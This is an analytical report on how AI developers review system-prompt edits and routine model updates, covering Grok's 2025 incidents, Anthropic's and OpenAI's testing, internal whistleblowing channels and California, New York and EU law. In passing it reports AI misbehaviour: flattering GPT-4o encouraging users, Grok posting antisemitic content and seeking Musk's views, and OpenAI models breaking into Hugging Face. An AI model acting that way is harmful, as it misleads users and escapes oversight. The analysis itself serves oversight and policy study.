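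An edit to the system prompt can weaken a safeguard. For example, someone tidying the text could accidentally delete an instruction to refuse help with weapons. An edit can also change a chatbot's opinions, honesty or manner, which capability tests barely measure.

### Grok's three failures

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. In 2025, Grok's instructions caused three scandals.

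In February, users noticed that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", Fortune (2025) reported. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture. That is a weak excuse, because a company can require a second person to approve changes so that a newcomer's mistake doesn't reach the public. xAI reversed the edit after users pointed it out. Press accounts describe the edit as short-lived but don't give a duration.

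At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, according to an xAI statement reproduced in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. For several hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies.

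This time xAI had a review process, but whoever made the edit bypassed it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. xAI also promised to add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and to have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

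xAI changed Grok's instructions at least twice in early July, once openly and once by accident. Over the July 4 weekend, it updated the public prompt to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the new instructions also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

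At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to separate software that feeds Grok added old instructions to the bot's prompt. Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The update was active for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI tested the old instructions separately to find out which ones had caused the trouble. It blamed a line telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", along with instructions to match the tone of a post and keep the reply engaging. In a hateful thread, these encouraged Grok to join in. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, since xAI had deliberately added a similar line about political correctness only days before.

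xAI said it normally tests Grok together with its prompt before releasing changes, but it did not say whether the software update had gone through those tests. It said it had deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system, and added new monitoring and pre-release processes, and that it would publish the new prompt. xAI also said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

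The promises from May had not prevented this. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the line xAI blamed never appeared in the history of its published prompts. Someone reading every published edit would have seen the July 4 change but not the old instructions. Willison recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use, because updating the public copy by hand was "clearly not adequate".

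In a July 12 post that Maginative reproduced, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, but that the underlying model had taken in too much "garbage". If a company's owner edits the prompt himself, a rule requiring an employee's approval may be a weak check.

A few days later, xAI edited the system prompt of Grok 4, its newest model, to fix two problems. According to the company's explanation, relayed by Willison (2025), Grok had searched the internet when asked for its surname and found a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". It had also looked up what Musk or xAI thought when asked for its opinion. The edit, which xAI published, was meant to make Grok rely on its own analysis.

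### Does xAI's safety framework cover prompt edits?

In August 2025, six weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI (2025) issued a Risk Management Framework that listed system prompts among its safeguards. xAI uses these prompts to instruct Grok to refuse clearly criminal requests that could cause severe harm, and not to deceive users. But the framework did not require anyone to review changes to the prompts.

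xAI's framework named sycophancy as a tendency to measure, on the grounds that it might make losing control of an AI system more likely. None of the three larger companies' frameworks covers sycophancy as clearly. However, xAI set no limit for it. The company's only numerical limit on this kind of behaviour was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. An edit could make Grok considerably more flattering and somewhat less honest without exceeding that limit.

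The December version (xAI, 2025) kept that limit and added that reviews before deployment cover benchmark results and how well safeguards work. It also made named "risk owners" responsible for periodic audits. Neither addition specifically mentions prompt edits.

Under the version that took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) does a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It "may" also run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model, after a serious incident, or when it has reason to believe that its case for accepting a model's risks has materially changed. Deleting the instruction to refuse dangerous requests could arguably meet the last condition, but telling Grok to ignore critics of Musk probably would not.

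xAI also seems to have stopped keeping its public prompts up to date. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 3, recorded the last update to the GitHub collection as December 2025. Perhaps xAI left Grok's prompts alone for five months, but given how often it edited them in 2025, it more likely changed them without publishing the results.

### What Anthropic publishes

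Anthropic began publishing Claude's system prompts in August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, although Neowin credited xAI in May 2025 with being the first frontier company to make its prompts public. Anthropic's *System prompts* page covers Claude's website and mobile apps, and keeps old versions alongside the current ones.

This archive shows prompt changes made without a new version number, such as the two Anthropic made to the prompt for Opus 4. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes a program he built to check the archive daily and summarise any changes. In September 2026 he compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The newer prompt had a long section on copyright, which he suspected was connected with a recent lawsuit by music publishers.

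Another change is closer to the warmer chatbot. To discourage users from becoming dependent on Claude, the prompt for Fable 5 had rules against thanking people merely for reaching out, inviting them to keep talking or repeating that the model was willing to talk. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't have these rules. Anthropic may have dropped them because the new model avoids these habits without being told, or may have moved them elsewhere. The archive doesn't include reasons, test results or the names of the people who approved an edit.

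The archive also omits some of the instructions Claude receives. Anthropic leaves out the prompts for Claude Code, its programming agent, and for Cowork, another agent product. It also leaves out blocks of instructions that Claude receives on the website for features such as memory and web search. Willison found that the rules for when Claude may end an abusive conversation had disappeared from the published prompt. When he asked Fable 5.1 about them, its answer still described the rules and attributed them to one of these unpublished blocks. An outsider reading only the archive could have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had abolished them.

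### Did prompt edits cause Claude's quality problems?

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods when Claude's answers got worse, and a prompt edit contributed to one of them. InfoQ (2025) reported that the other, in August and early September 2025, was caused by three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models. The model seemed worse to users, although Anthropic had not deliberately changed it or its instructions.

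The second period was in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in products built around the model:

| Change | In effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long Claude thinks | March 4 to April 7 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | A bug kept deleting it, so Claude became forgetful |
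| Prompt instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Coding quality fell |

The prompt instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no decline on the chosen evaluations. After users complained about Claude Code, staff ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

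A short instruction about style made the model measurably worse at its work, even though staff had tested the instruction. Prompt edits don't change a model's underlying knowledge, but they can affect how well it uses that knowledge. Anthropic found that the new line caused the damage in combination with other prompt changes. The GPT-4o update similarly combined changes that had looked harmless separately.

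Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It also promised to roll out any change that might reduce intelligence gradually, and to add a "soak period" in which staff observe the change before extending it.

These are the most specific controls on prompt edits that any of these companies has described, but Anthropic announced them for Claude Code. Its account doesn't mention the chatbot on Claude's website, where a change of tone would matter most. The controls also focus on intelligence, so a line that made Claude warmer without changing its coding scores might pass all of them.

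The new tests have probably been used a lot since. Anthropic later cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt because its Fable 5 models worked better with fewer instructions, according to The Decoder. Evidently, a developer can rewrite most of a product's instructions without outsiders considering the result a new model.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google are much less open about their prompts. The Future of Life Institute found that neither published the system prompts of its deployed models. In April, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major lab that published them for its chat products. He had also quoted the base instructions for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so outsiders can read at least some of OpenAI's prompts.

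It is harder to tell how OpenAI or Google reviews an edit to the system prompt. In its account of the flattering GPT-4o, OpenAI describes in detail how it tests retrained models, but doesn't say who checked the emergency prompt edit. It later promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models, which may or may not include changes to their instructions. At Google, the reviewers who handle applications would presumably check a prompt edit in the Gemini app, but Google's description of them doesn't specify whether they see every edit.

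### What each check would catch

The faults at xAI and Anthropic suggest which methods work against which mistakes.

| Method | Problem it would probably catch | Problem it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person | Grok's February instruction | Harmless-looking wording with unexpected effects, such as Claude's length limit |
| Automated tests of every edit | Claude's length limit, if the tests are broad enough | Behaviour for which nobody has written a test |
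| Staged rollout | Grok's July posts, while few people could see them | Flattery that users enjoy |
| Publication | Grok's February instruction, which users did catch | Text that other software adds later |

Approval also has to be technically impossible to skip. xAI already had a review process in May 2025, but someone could still change the live prompt without going through it. If the servers had accepted only text approved by two people, an employee acting alone could not have made that change.

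Even that would not have been enough in July, because the harmful text came in through a change to other software. Ordinary code review can miss such problems. Anthropic reported that its bug with deleted reasoning got past several human and automated reviews and tests of the whole system. A developer would do better to check the complete text that reaches the model, including anything other software adds, and to test Grok's replies in hostile threads as well as friendly ones.

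Most edits to a chatbot's manner are not emergencies, but strict review would need exceptions for those that are. A week's soak period would have been too long while ChatGPT was congratulating people for stopping their medication. A company could let staff restore an earlier, approved prompt immediately, and let them make a new emergency edit on condition that someone reviews it the next day.

Suppose a developer makes the chatbot warmer by adding one sentence to the system prompt: "Be warm, and support the user's choices." A second engineer reads it and sees nothing wrong. The chatbot does no worse on automated tests of mathematics and coding, and the first users to get the new version like it. To catch the problem, someone would have to ask the chatbot about the brother-in-law's restaurant with and without the new sentence, and compare the answers. That might take ten minutes, but none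 of these companies has publicly committed to doing it for every edit to its chatbot's prompt.

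## Where are concerns about an ordinary update heard now?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a concern such as "this version flatters people" goes first to the staff preparing the launch, whose managers can act on it or overrule it. Since 2025, OpenAI has added tests for some related harms. It also has a written policy under which any employee's concern could in principle reach the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic has an internal forum for general safety concerns, but its best-documented reporting channel is for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google has published the least about how an employee's concern reaches a reviewer. None of the three appears to let the person who raises such a concern stop a release.

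### What OpenAI added to its tests

The clearest change since the GPT-4o episode is that OpenAI now tests for some of these concerns. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), the company added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania, to its baseline safety tests for future models. It already tested answers about suicide and self-harm.

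OpenAI has a method for turning a qualitative concern into a measurement. Staff define the harm, look for it in real conversations and test questions, and check their definitions with outside clinicians. Staff then write a detailed guide to good and bad answers, retrain the model, and measure again. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers or rating the model's. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, so the scores still depend on judgement.

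OpenAI's automated graders found that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. It had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so the same share would be about 1.35 million people.

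However, emotional reliance is much narrower than flattery. OpenAI is looking for people who become attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. The man with the restaurant plan asked one question about money and received a bad answer. He is neither attached to ChatGPT nor delusional, so the warmer chatbot could pass both new tests.

OpenAI has a test for sycophancy and published GPT-5's scores in August 2025, but it has not included such scores in every system card since then.

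### GPT-5.3 Instant

GPT-5.3 Instant, a small OpenAI release from early 2026, was a faster model for everyday chats that was meant to give fewer caveats and interrupt the conversation less. For this launch, OpenAI introduced tests in which a simulated user keeps talking to the model and reacts to its answers. Such tests can reveal problems that build up over a long exchange, which a fixed list of questions would miss.

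OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant although it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant, on self-harm and forbidden sexual content, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). The share of messages that complied with OpenAI's policies also fell slightly on mental health, from 100% to 98.5%, but rose on emotional reliance, from 95.2% to 99.2%.

For self-harm, OpenAI's reason was that staff had not seen an increase in bad answers during online trials with real users. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. For sexual content, it relied on separate safeguards in ChatGPT.

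This decision was better informed than the one in April 2025 because OpenAI looked for the specific harm in the online trial instead of treating users' approval as a sign of safety. But online trials are poor at detecting rare harms. OpenAI had estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI did not give the size of its trial, but in a week-long trial with 100,000 people, about 150 would have such conversations. If the share of them who received a bad answer doubled from 2% to 4%, only three more people would be affected, and staff could easily miss the change.

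As with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a lower score on a safety test did not stop the release. The card doesn't identify who decided that the decline was acceptable or mention the Safety Advisory Group. It also doesn't include a score for sycophancy.

### Are small updates easier to see?

OpenAI now publishes safety results for some updates that would probably have gone undocumented in GPT-4o's first year. On October 3, 2025, the company changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, but it didn't announce the change until more than three weeks later, when it published the test results in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The next month, the GPT-5.1 system card described the new tests as part of OpenAI's "pre-deployment safety review".

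By the following summer, OpenAI was publishing faster. Its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) came out the day ChatGPT's default models changed. It distinguishes the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, which shared a name but were used in different products. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of its cards, lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another to Luna dated October 29.

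OpenAI has therefore partly kept its promise to be more open about small changes. Outsiders still can't tell how many updates are missing from the index, and OpenAI usually publishes a card at the same time as the release, so they can't object beforehand.

It is harder to tell whether testers' opinions have more influence. OpenAI does not appear to have named any model update that it stopped because a tester thought the tone was wrong. In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that the company was moving the Model Behavior team, whose members had thought the flattering version of GPT-4o seemed off, into its larger post-training group. Working more closely with the people who train the models should help these specialists in tone fix problems early. But they also had to answer to the head of that group, who might be less keen to hear that a finished model shouldn't be released. It is unclear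 how OpenAI has organised this work since then.

### The advisory council and adult mode

In October 2025, OpenAI also set up an outside group to advise it on users' well-being. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced specialists in psychology, child development and human-computer interaction, who were to meet regularly with staff and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI had already asked individual members which parental controls to build first and how to word a message to parents whose child might be in distress.

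The council's members are the kind of people who might notice that a chatbot has become too agreeable, but the council can't stop a release. OpenAI wrote that it remains responsible for its own decisions. It also didn't promise to show the council each new version of ChatGPT, so members might learn about a change of tone when they use the product themselves.

The best test of the council's influence so far was a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. Sam Altman announced it on X in October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council. The announcement surprised his employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report.

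OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. The members unanimously objected that minors would find a way to access erotica and that it could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot. One of them, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

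Employees also raised concerns about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and the loss of real relationships. At one point, OpenAI's age detection classified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have admitted about 12 million of them.

In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch without setting a new date, but said adult mode was still coming. It wanted to work on other products first, and said internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company was still working out how to give users more freedom while keeping its safety standards high.

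Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had put the project on hold indefinitely. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* said that by then investors as well as staff had objected, and that the company wanted to wait for long-term research. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, said the feature was still under study and had no launch date.

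The objections may well have mattered, but the council's part in the outcome is uncertain. OpenAI continued with the plan for weeks after the unanimous warning and stopped only when it also faced a serious technical fault and unhappy investors. It was also cutting back elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) counted adult mode as OpenAI's third major product reversal in a week, after the company shut down its Sora video app and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. Most of what is known about the internal dispute comes from two newspapers' reports, and OpenAI has not published the council's advice.

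Adult mode was also easier to oppose than a routine update. Altman had announced it months in advance, it had an obvious connection to children's safety, and critics could cite the 12% error rate. Critics of a slightly more flattering version of ChatGPT would have no advance announcement to object to and probably no figure as alarming. Investors would be unlikely to hear of the update before release, and might welcome it if people used the chatbot more.

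### Before a launch at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's ordinary testing covers more than catastrophic risk. The company describes tests for deception, work with outside experts on topics in its Usage Policy, and research on the emotional effects of AI. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported reducing sycophancy and the model's tendency to encourage delusional thinking. So Anthropic measures behavior very close to what worries the tester, at least for some named models.

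Anthropic also has staff who work on Claude's character. It has published a constitution describing the values, knowledge and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who led the character work, was the constitution's main author. A tester at Anthropic could therefore take a concern about flattery to these staff and cite the constitution as a written standard. But Anthropic has not said whether the staff can hold back a release or only recommend changes.

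The company publishes a system card or an addendum with each new model family. These documents may not cover a later change to a model's tone, and an outsider would struggle to find out whether anyone had repeated the sycophancy tests.

At Google, where a tester takes a concern depends on what has changed. A concern about a newly trained Gemini model would presumably go to the Launch Review forum. For changes to the Gemini app, Google describes "launch infrastructure", centralised expert risk reviews and forums for particular applications. The launch infrastructure is probably internal software that sends each launch to the right reviewers. If so, a change that the product team doesn't register as a launch might get no review.

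Google also has a Content Adversarial Red Team, which completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, using unstructured attacks to find risks that standard tests might miss. The team is a promising place for a qualitative concern because its testers can follow a hunch. But they simulate malicious users, so they may not find problems like the warmer chatbot's, which arise with honest users.

Google's account of these reviews doesn't explain how an employee who isn't involved in them can object, or what happens when a reviewer and a product manager disagree. The reviewers can presumably demand changes before a launch, since they decide whether the protections are adequate. It is less clear whether they would treat excessive warmth as a matter of protection, since the content policies Google names as examples cover child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information.

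### Reporting a concern formally

If the launch managers hear the tester's concern and release the warmer chatbot anyway, the next step at OpenAI is the Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI (2026) revised in January. It encourages employees, contractors and interns to speak up about "something that feels off", which is almost exactly how the expert testers described GPT-4o in April 2025.

The policy separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". An employee can report a safety concern without identifying a broken rule, as long as they believe in good faith that a model could harm customers or anyone else and that the matter needs more attention. The policy's examples include misleading outputs that could cause harm, gaps in launch processes, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. A chatbot that praises a reckless investment plausibly fits the first example.

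OpenAI prefers staff to discuss such concerns with colleagues first. If that fails or they feel uncomfortable doing so, they can go to the Compliance team directly or through the Integrity Line, which has taken anonymous reports since April 2024. Compliance then consults people who know the subject and tries to find out whether the right decision-makers had enough information.

Compliance may conclude that the release is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making, or it may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy therefore gives OpenAI's severe-risk body a way to learn of a routine update that would never reach it under its own framework.

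The first outcome seems much more likely for a worry about tone. Under the policy, employees who disagree with a decision should consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, and disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong. The decision to launch the flattering GPT-4o might have passed that test, because the staff involved meant well, had good results from users, and had discussed the testers' doubts. Compliance could have found that the right people had considered the right information, even though those people were wrong about the model.

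Safety concerns also get a less formal process than misconduct reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks that the investigators have no conflict of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the policy sets no deadline and doesn't mention a check for conflicts, so the experts whom Compliance consults could be the people who approved the launch. OpenAI says this isn't a formal investigation because its purpose is to improve decisions. That makes sense when nobody is accused of anything, but the policy doesn't let Compliance pause a release during its review, which could take longer than the roughly four days that the flattering GPT-4o was in general use.

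Anthropic divides staff concerns among three channels. The table compares them with OpenAI's formal channel.

| Channel | Would a worry about flattery fit? | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Compliance team or Integrity Line | Yes, if the employee thinks it could cause harm | Compliance closes the matter or refers it upwards, possibly to the Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic's general forum for safety concerns | Yes | Anthropic doesn't specify |
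| Anthropic's emergency alert system | Probably not, because it deals with harmful uses of the company's services | Staff respond to the incident |
| Anthropic's anonymous channel for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Only if the update also breaks a commitment | The Responsible Scaling Officer handles the report |

The anonymous channel has its own written policy. Anthropic released a new version to staff in February 2026 and published it in March. The revision added ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach before accusing anyone. That should help in doubtful cases, but the test is still whether someone broke the Responsible Scaling Policy, and an update that only makes Claude more flattering almost certainly would not break it.

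The tester could still look for a breach. If the warmer training had also weakened Claude's refusals, the company might have departed from the protections described in its latest Risk Report, and the anonymous channel would be the right place to report that. An employee whose real concern is flattery therefore has a reason to write about refusals instead. The officer might then investigate the refusals, find them intact, and close the case without considering flattery.

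AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, noted that Anthropic's document is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Other misconduct falls under internal policies that were not public when AIWI wrote. Those policies might cover more, but an update that harms people without breaking a rule might not count as misconduct under them either.

Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet legal requirements. Unlike the Responsible Scaling Policy, it covers harmful manipulation, so a tester might find it easier to connect flattery with this framework. But Anthropic describes the anonymous channel as specifically for commitments under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

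The general forum is therefore the natural place for the tester's concern. Anthropic describes it as a place to suggest safety improvements, and promises confidentiality and protection from retaliation across all three channels. Anthropic doesn't say who must read or answer posts there. In a healthy company, a post might work better than a formal report, because a colleague who knows how to test for flattery could reply within the hour. Managers who had already made up their minds could presumably ignore the post.

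Outsiders have only recently been able to make this comparison. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, OpenAI reported that its whistleblowing policy was public, while Anthropic reported having a private one.

### After the release

Once an update is out, many more people can notice a problem, though by then some may have acted on bad advice. All three companies collect complaints. Google asks for user feedback, examines logs, and watches social media. Anthropic has an email address for safety issues, and OpenAI takes reports through support tickets and online forms.

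Customer complaints can change a chatbot's tone quickly. Users of GPT-5.2 objected that it kept telling them to take a breath or assuring them they weren't broken, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Data Phoenix, an AI news site, reported that OpenAI used this feedback in developing GPT-5.3 Instant and acknowledged that such faults were unlikely to show up in benchmarks.

But users may complain or leave when a chatbot annoys them by treating an ordinary question as a mental health crisis, while they may never complain about mild flattery. A company that adjusts its models mainly in response to complaints and cancellations will therefore tend to correct coldness and preachiness faster than flattery. GPT-5.3 Instant's lower self-harm scores are a reason to test for this whenever a company relaxes a model's tone, though they don't prove that it happened, since OpenAI didn't explain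 what caused them.

For more serious problems, OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI says it may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether the event is a safety incident and how severe it is, then investigate the cause and limit the damage. The company describes the plan as broad, but its public summary doesn't define an incident. A chatbot encouraging someone to stop taking medication would surely count, but thousands of conversations that are each a little too encouraging might not, because no single one looks like an incident.

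Outside groups can test a chatbot without the company's permission. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after extensive testing found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A month earlier, OpenAI had published results showing that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all six of the company's tests for users under 18.

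Both findings could be correct. OpenAI compared two models on difficult conversations, while the outside testers judged a finished product against their own standard. A model can improve in every category and still not be safe enough for a 14-year-old, so a company that checks only whether a new version is better than the last can miss a problem that both versions share.

The press has had more visible influence than most of the formal channels. Journalists revealed the Model Behavior team's warning about GPT-4o and the council's objections to adult mode, both times relying on people willing to describe internal disputes. OpenAI's confidentiality agreements still bar current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. An employee who talks to a reporter about an unreleased model takes a much greater risk than one who writes to Compliance.

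Lawsuits are the slowest channel. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) disclosed that a court had combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerged in court. If the cases bring internal messages to light, a tester's written objection could matter a great deal, even if the launch managers dismissed it at the time. The man who lost his savings on the restaurant would probably have a weaker case than these plaintiffs, since he would have to show that he invested because of ChatGPT's encouragement and not because he already wanted to.

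## What does the law require when a deployed model changes?

None of the main AI laws in California, New York or the EU requires a developer to review every routine update. California's SB 53 requires a public report when a developer "substantially" modifies one of its most powerful models, and New York will soon require the same. The EU's code of practice goes further and calls for a new risk assessment when a change undermines the case for a model's safety. All three deal with severe risks, so the warmer chatbot probably wouldn't trigger any of them.

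Consumer protection law and rules for companion chatbots more directly address the harm a flattering chatbot might do. Most of these apply either to every version of a product or only after someone gets hurt. The main exception is a California law on children's chatbots, which will require a risk assessment before some releases.

| Law | Change that triggers a duty | In force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
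| SB 53 (California) | Release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | January 1, 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | A change that materially undermines the reasons for accepting a model's risks | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
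| SB 243 (California) | None, since it covers every version of a companion chatbot | January 1, 2026 | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| SB 1119 (California) | Release of a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot | July 1, 2027 | Harmed children and their parents can sue |

### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so an update could bring a model above that threshold.

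A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. Nobody outside the company has to approve the release.

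SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in a published framework how it decides whether a change qualifies. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, therefore advises developers to write a definition into their internal policies.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company designates as its framework under SB 53, does not use the phrase. Its closest provision concerns material changes in capability, and OpenAI limits that provision to models that fall under the EU's AI Act. Google DeepMind also makes the judgement itself. OpenAI published safety results for an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna, but outsiders cannot tell from its framework whether the company thought the law required it to.

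The law may encourage vagueness, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. If a company promised to treat a five-point rise on any biology test as a substantial modification, then released an update with a six-point rise and no report, the violation would be obvious. A promise to use "holistic judgement" is much harder to break. But a framework that doesn't explain how the company decides what counts as a substantial modification may itself violate the law. Only California's Attorney General can bring a case over either violation.

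The penalty also may not cover breaches of the documents that set up the severe-risk bodies. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that a separate Frontier Compliance Framework meets the law's requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. If its staff wrongly kept an update from the Safety Advisory Group, they would break the Preparedness Framework but not necessarily SB 53. A materially misleading public statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk could still violate the law.

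Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, thought the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law mostly lets a company "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law, but it is unclear whether the office opened an investigation.

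### Would a warmer tone count in California?

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
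- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The warmer chatbot fails this test for two reasons. First, millions of people could each lose money on a bad plan that it praised, but those would be separate incidents. Second, praising a restaurant isn't on the list. The nearest item is theft, which includes theft by false pretense, but the chatbot doesn't take the man's savings.

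The developer might still decide that it had substantially modified the model. It would then have to publish a report, but it could state there that the catastrophic risks were unchanged and not mention flattery. If the developer produced the same tone by adding a sentence to the system prompt, it probably wouldn't need to publish a report, since the law defines a frontier model by its training.

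California must review parts of SB 53 every year. By January 1, 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer, but it doesn't have to review the term "substantially modified." In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) regard SB 53 as a first step, meant to produce evidence for later policy. They argue that early choices, such as how detailed the frameworks must be, will shape how California manages these risks for years. A regulator could settle much of the uncertainty about updates by requiring a usable test for substantially modified models.

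SB 53 didn't cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August OpenAI, the only developer known to have asked for a broader SB 53, asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing. That would do a lot to address dangerous unreleased models, but it wouldn't change what the law requires when a developer alters a released model's tone.

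### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law now closely resembles California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

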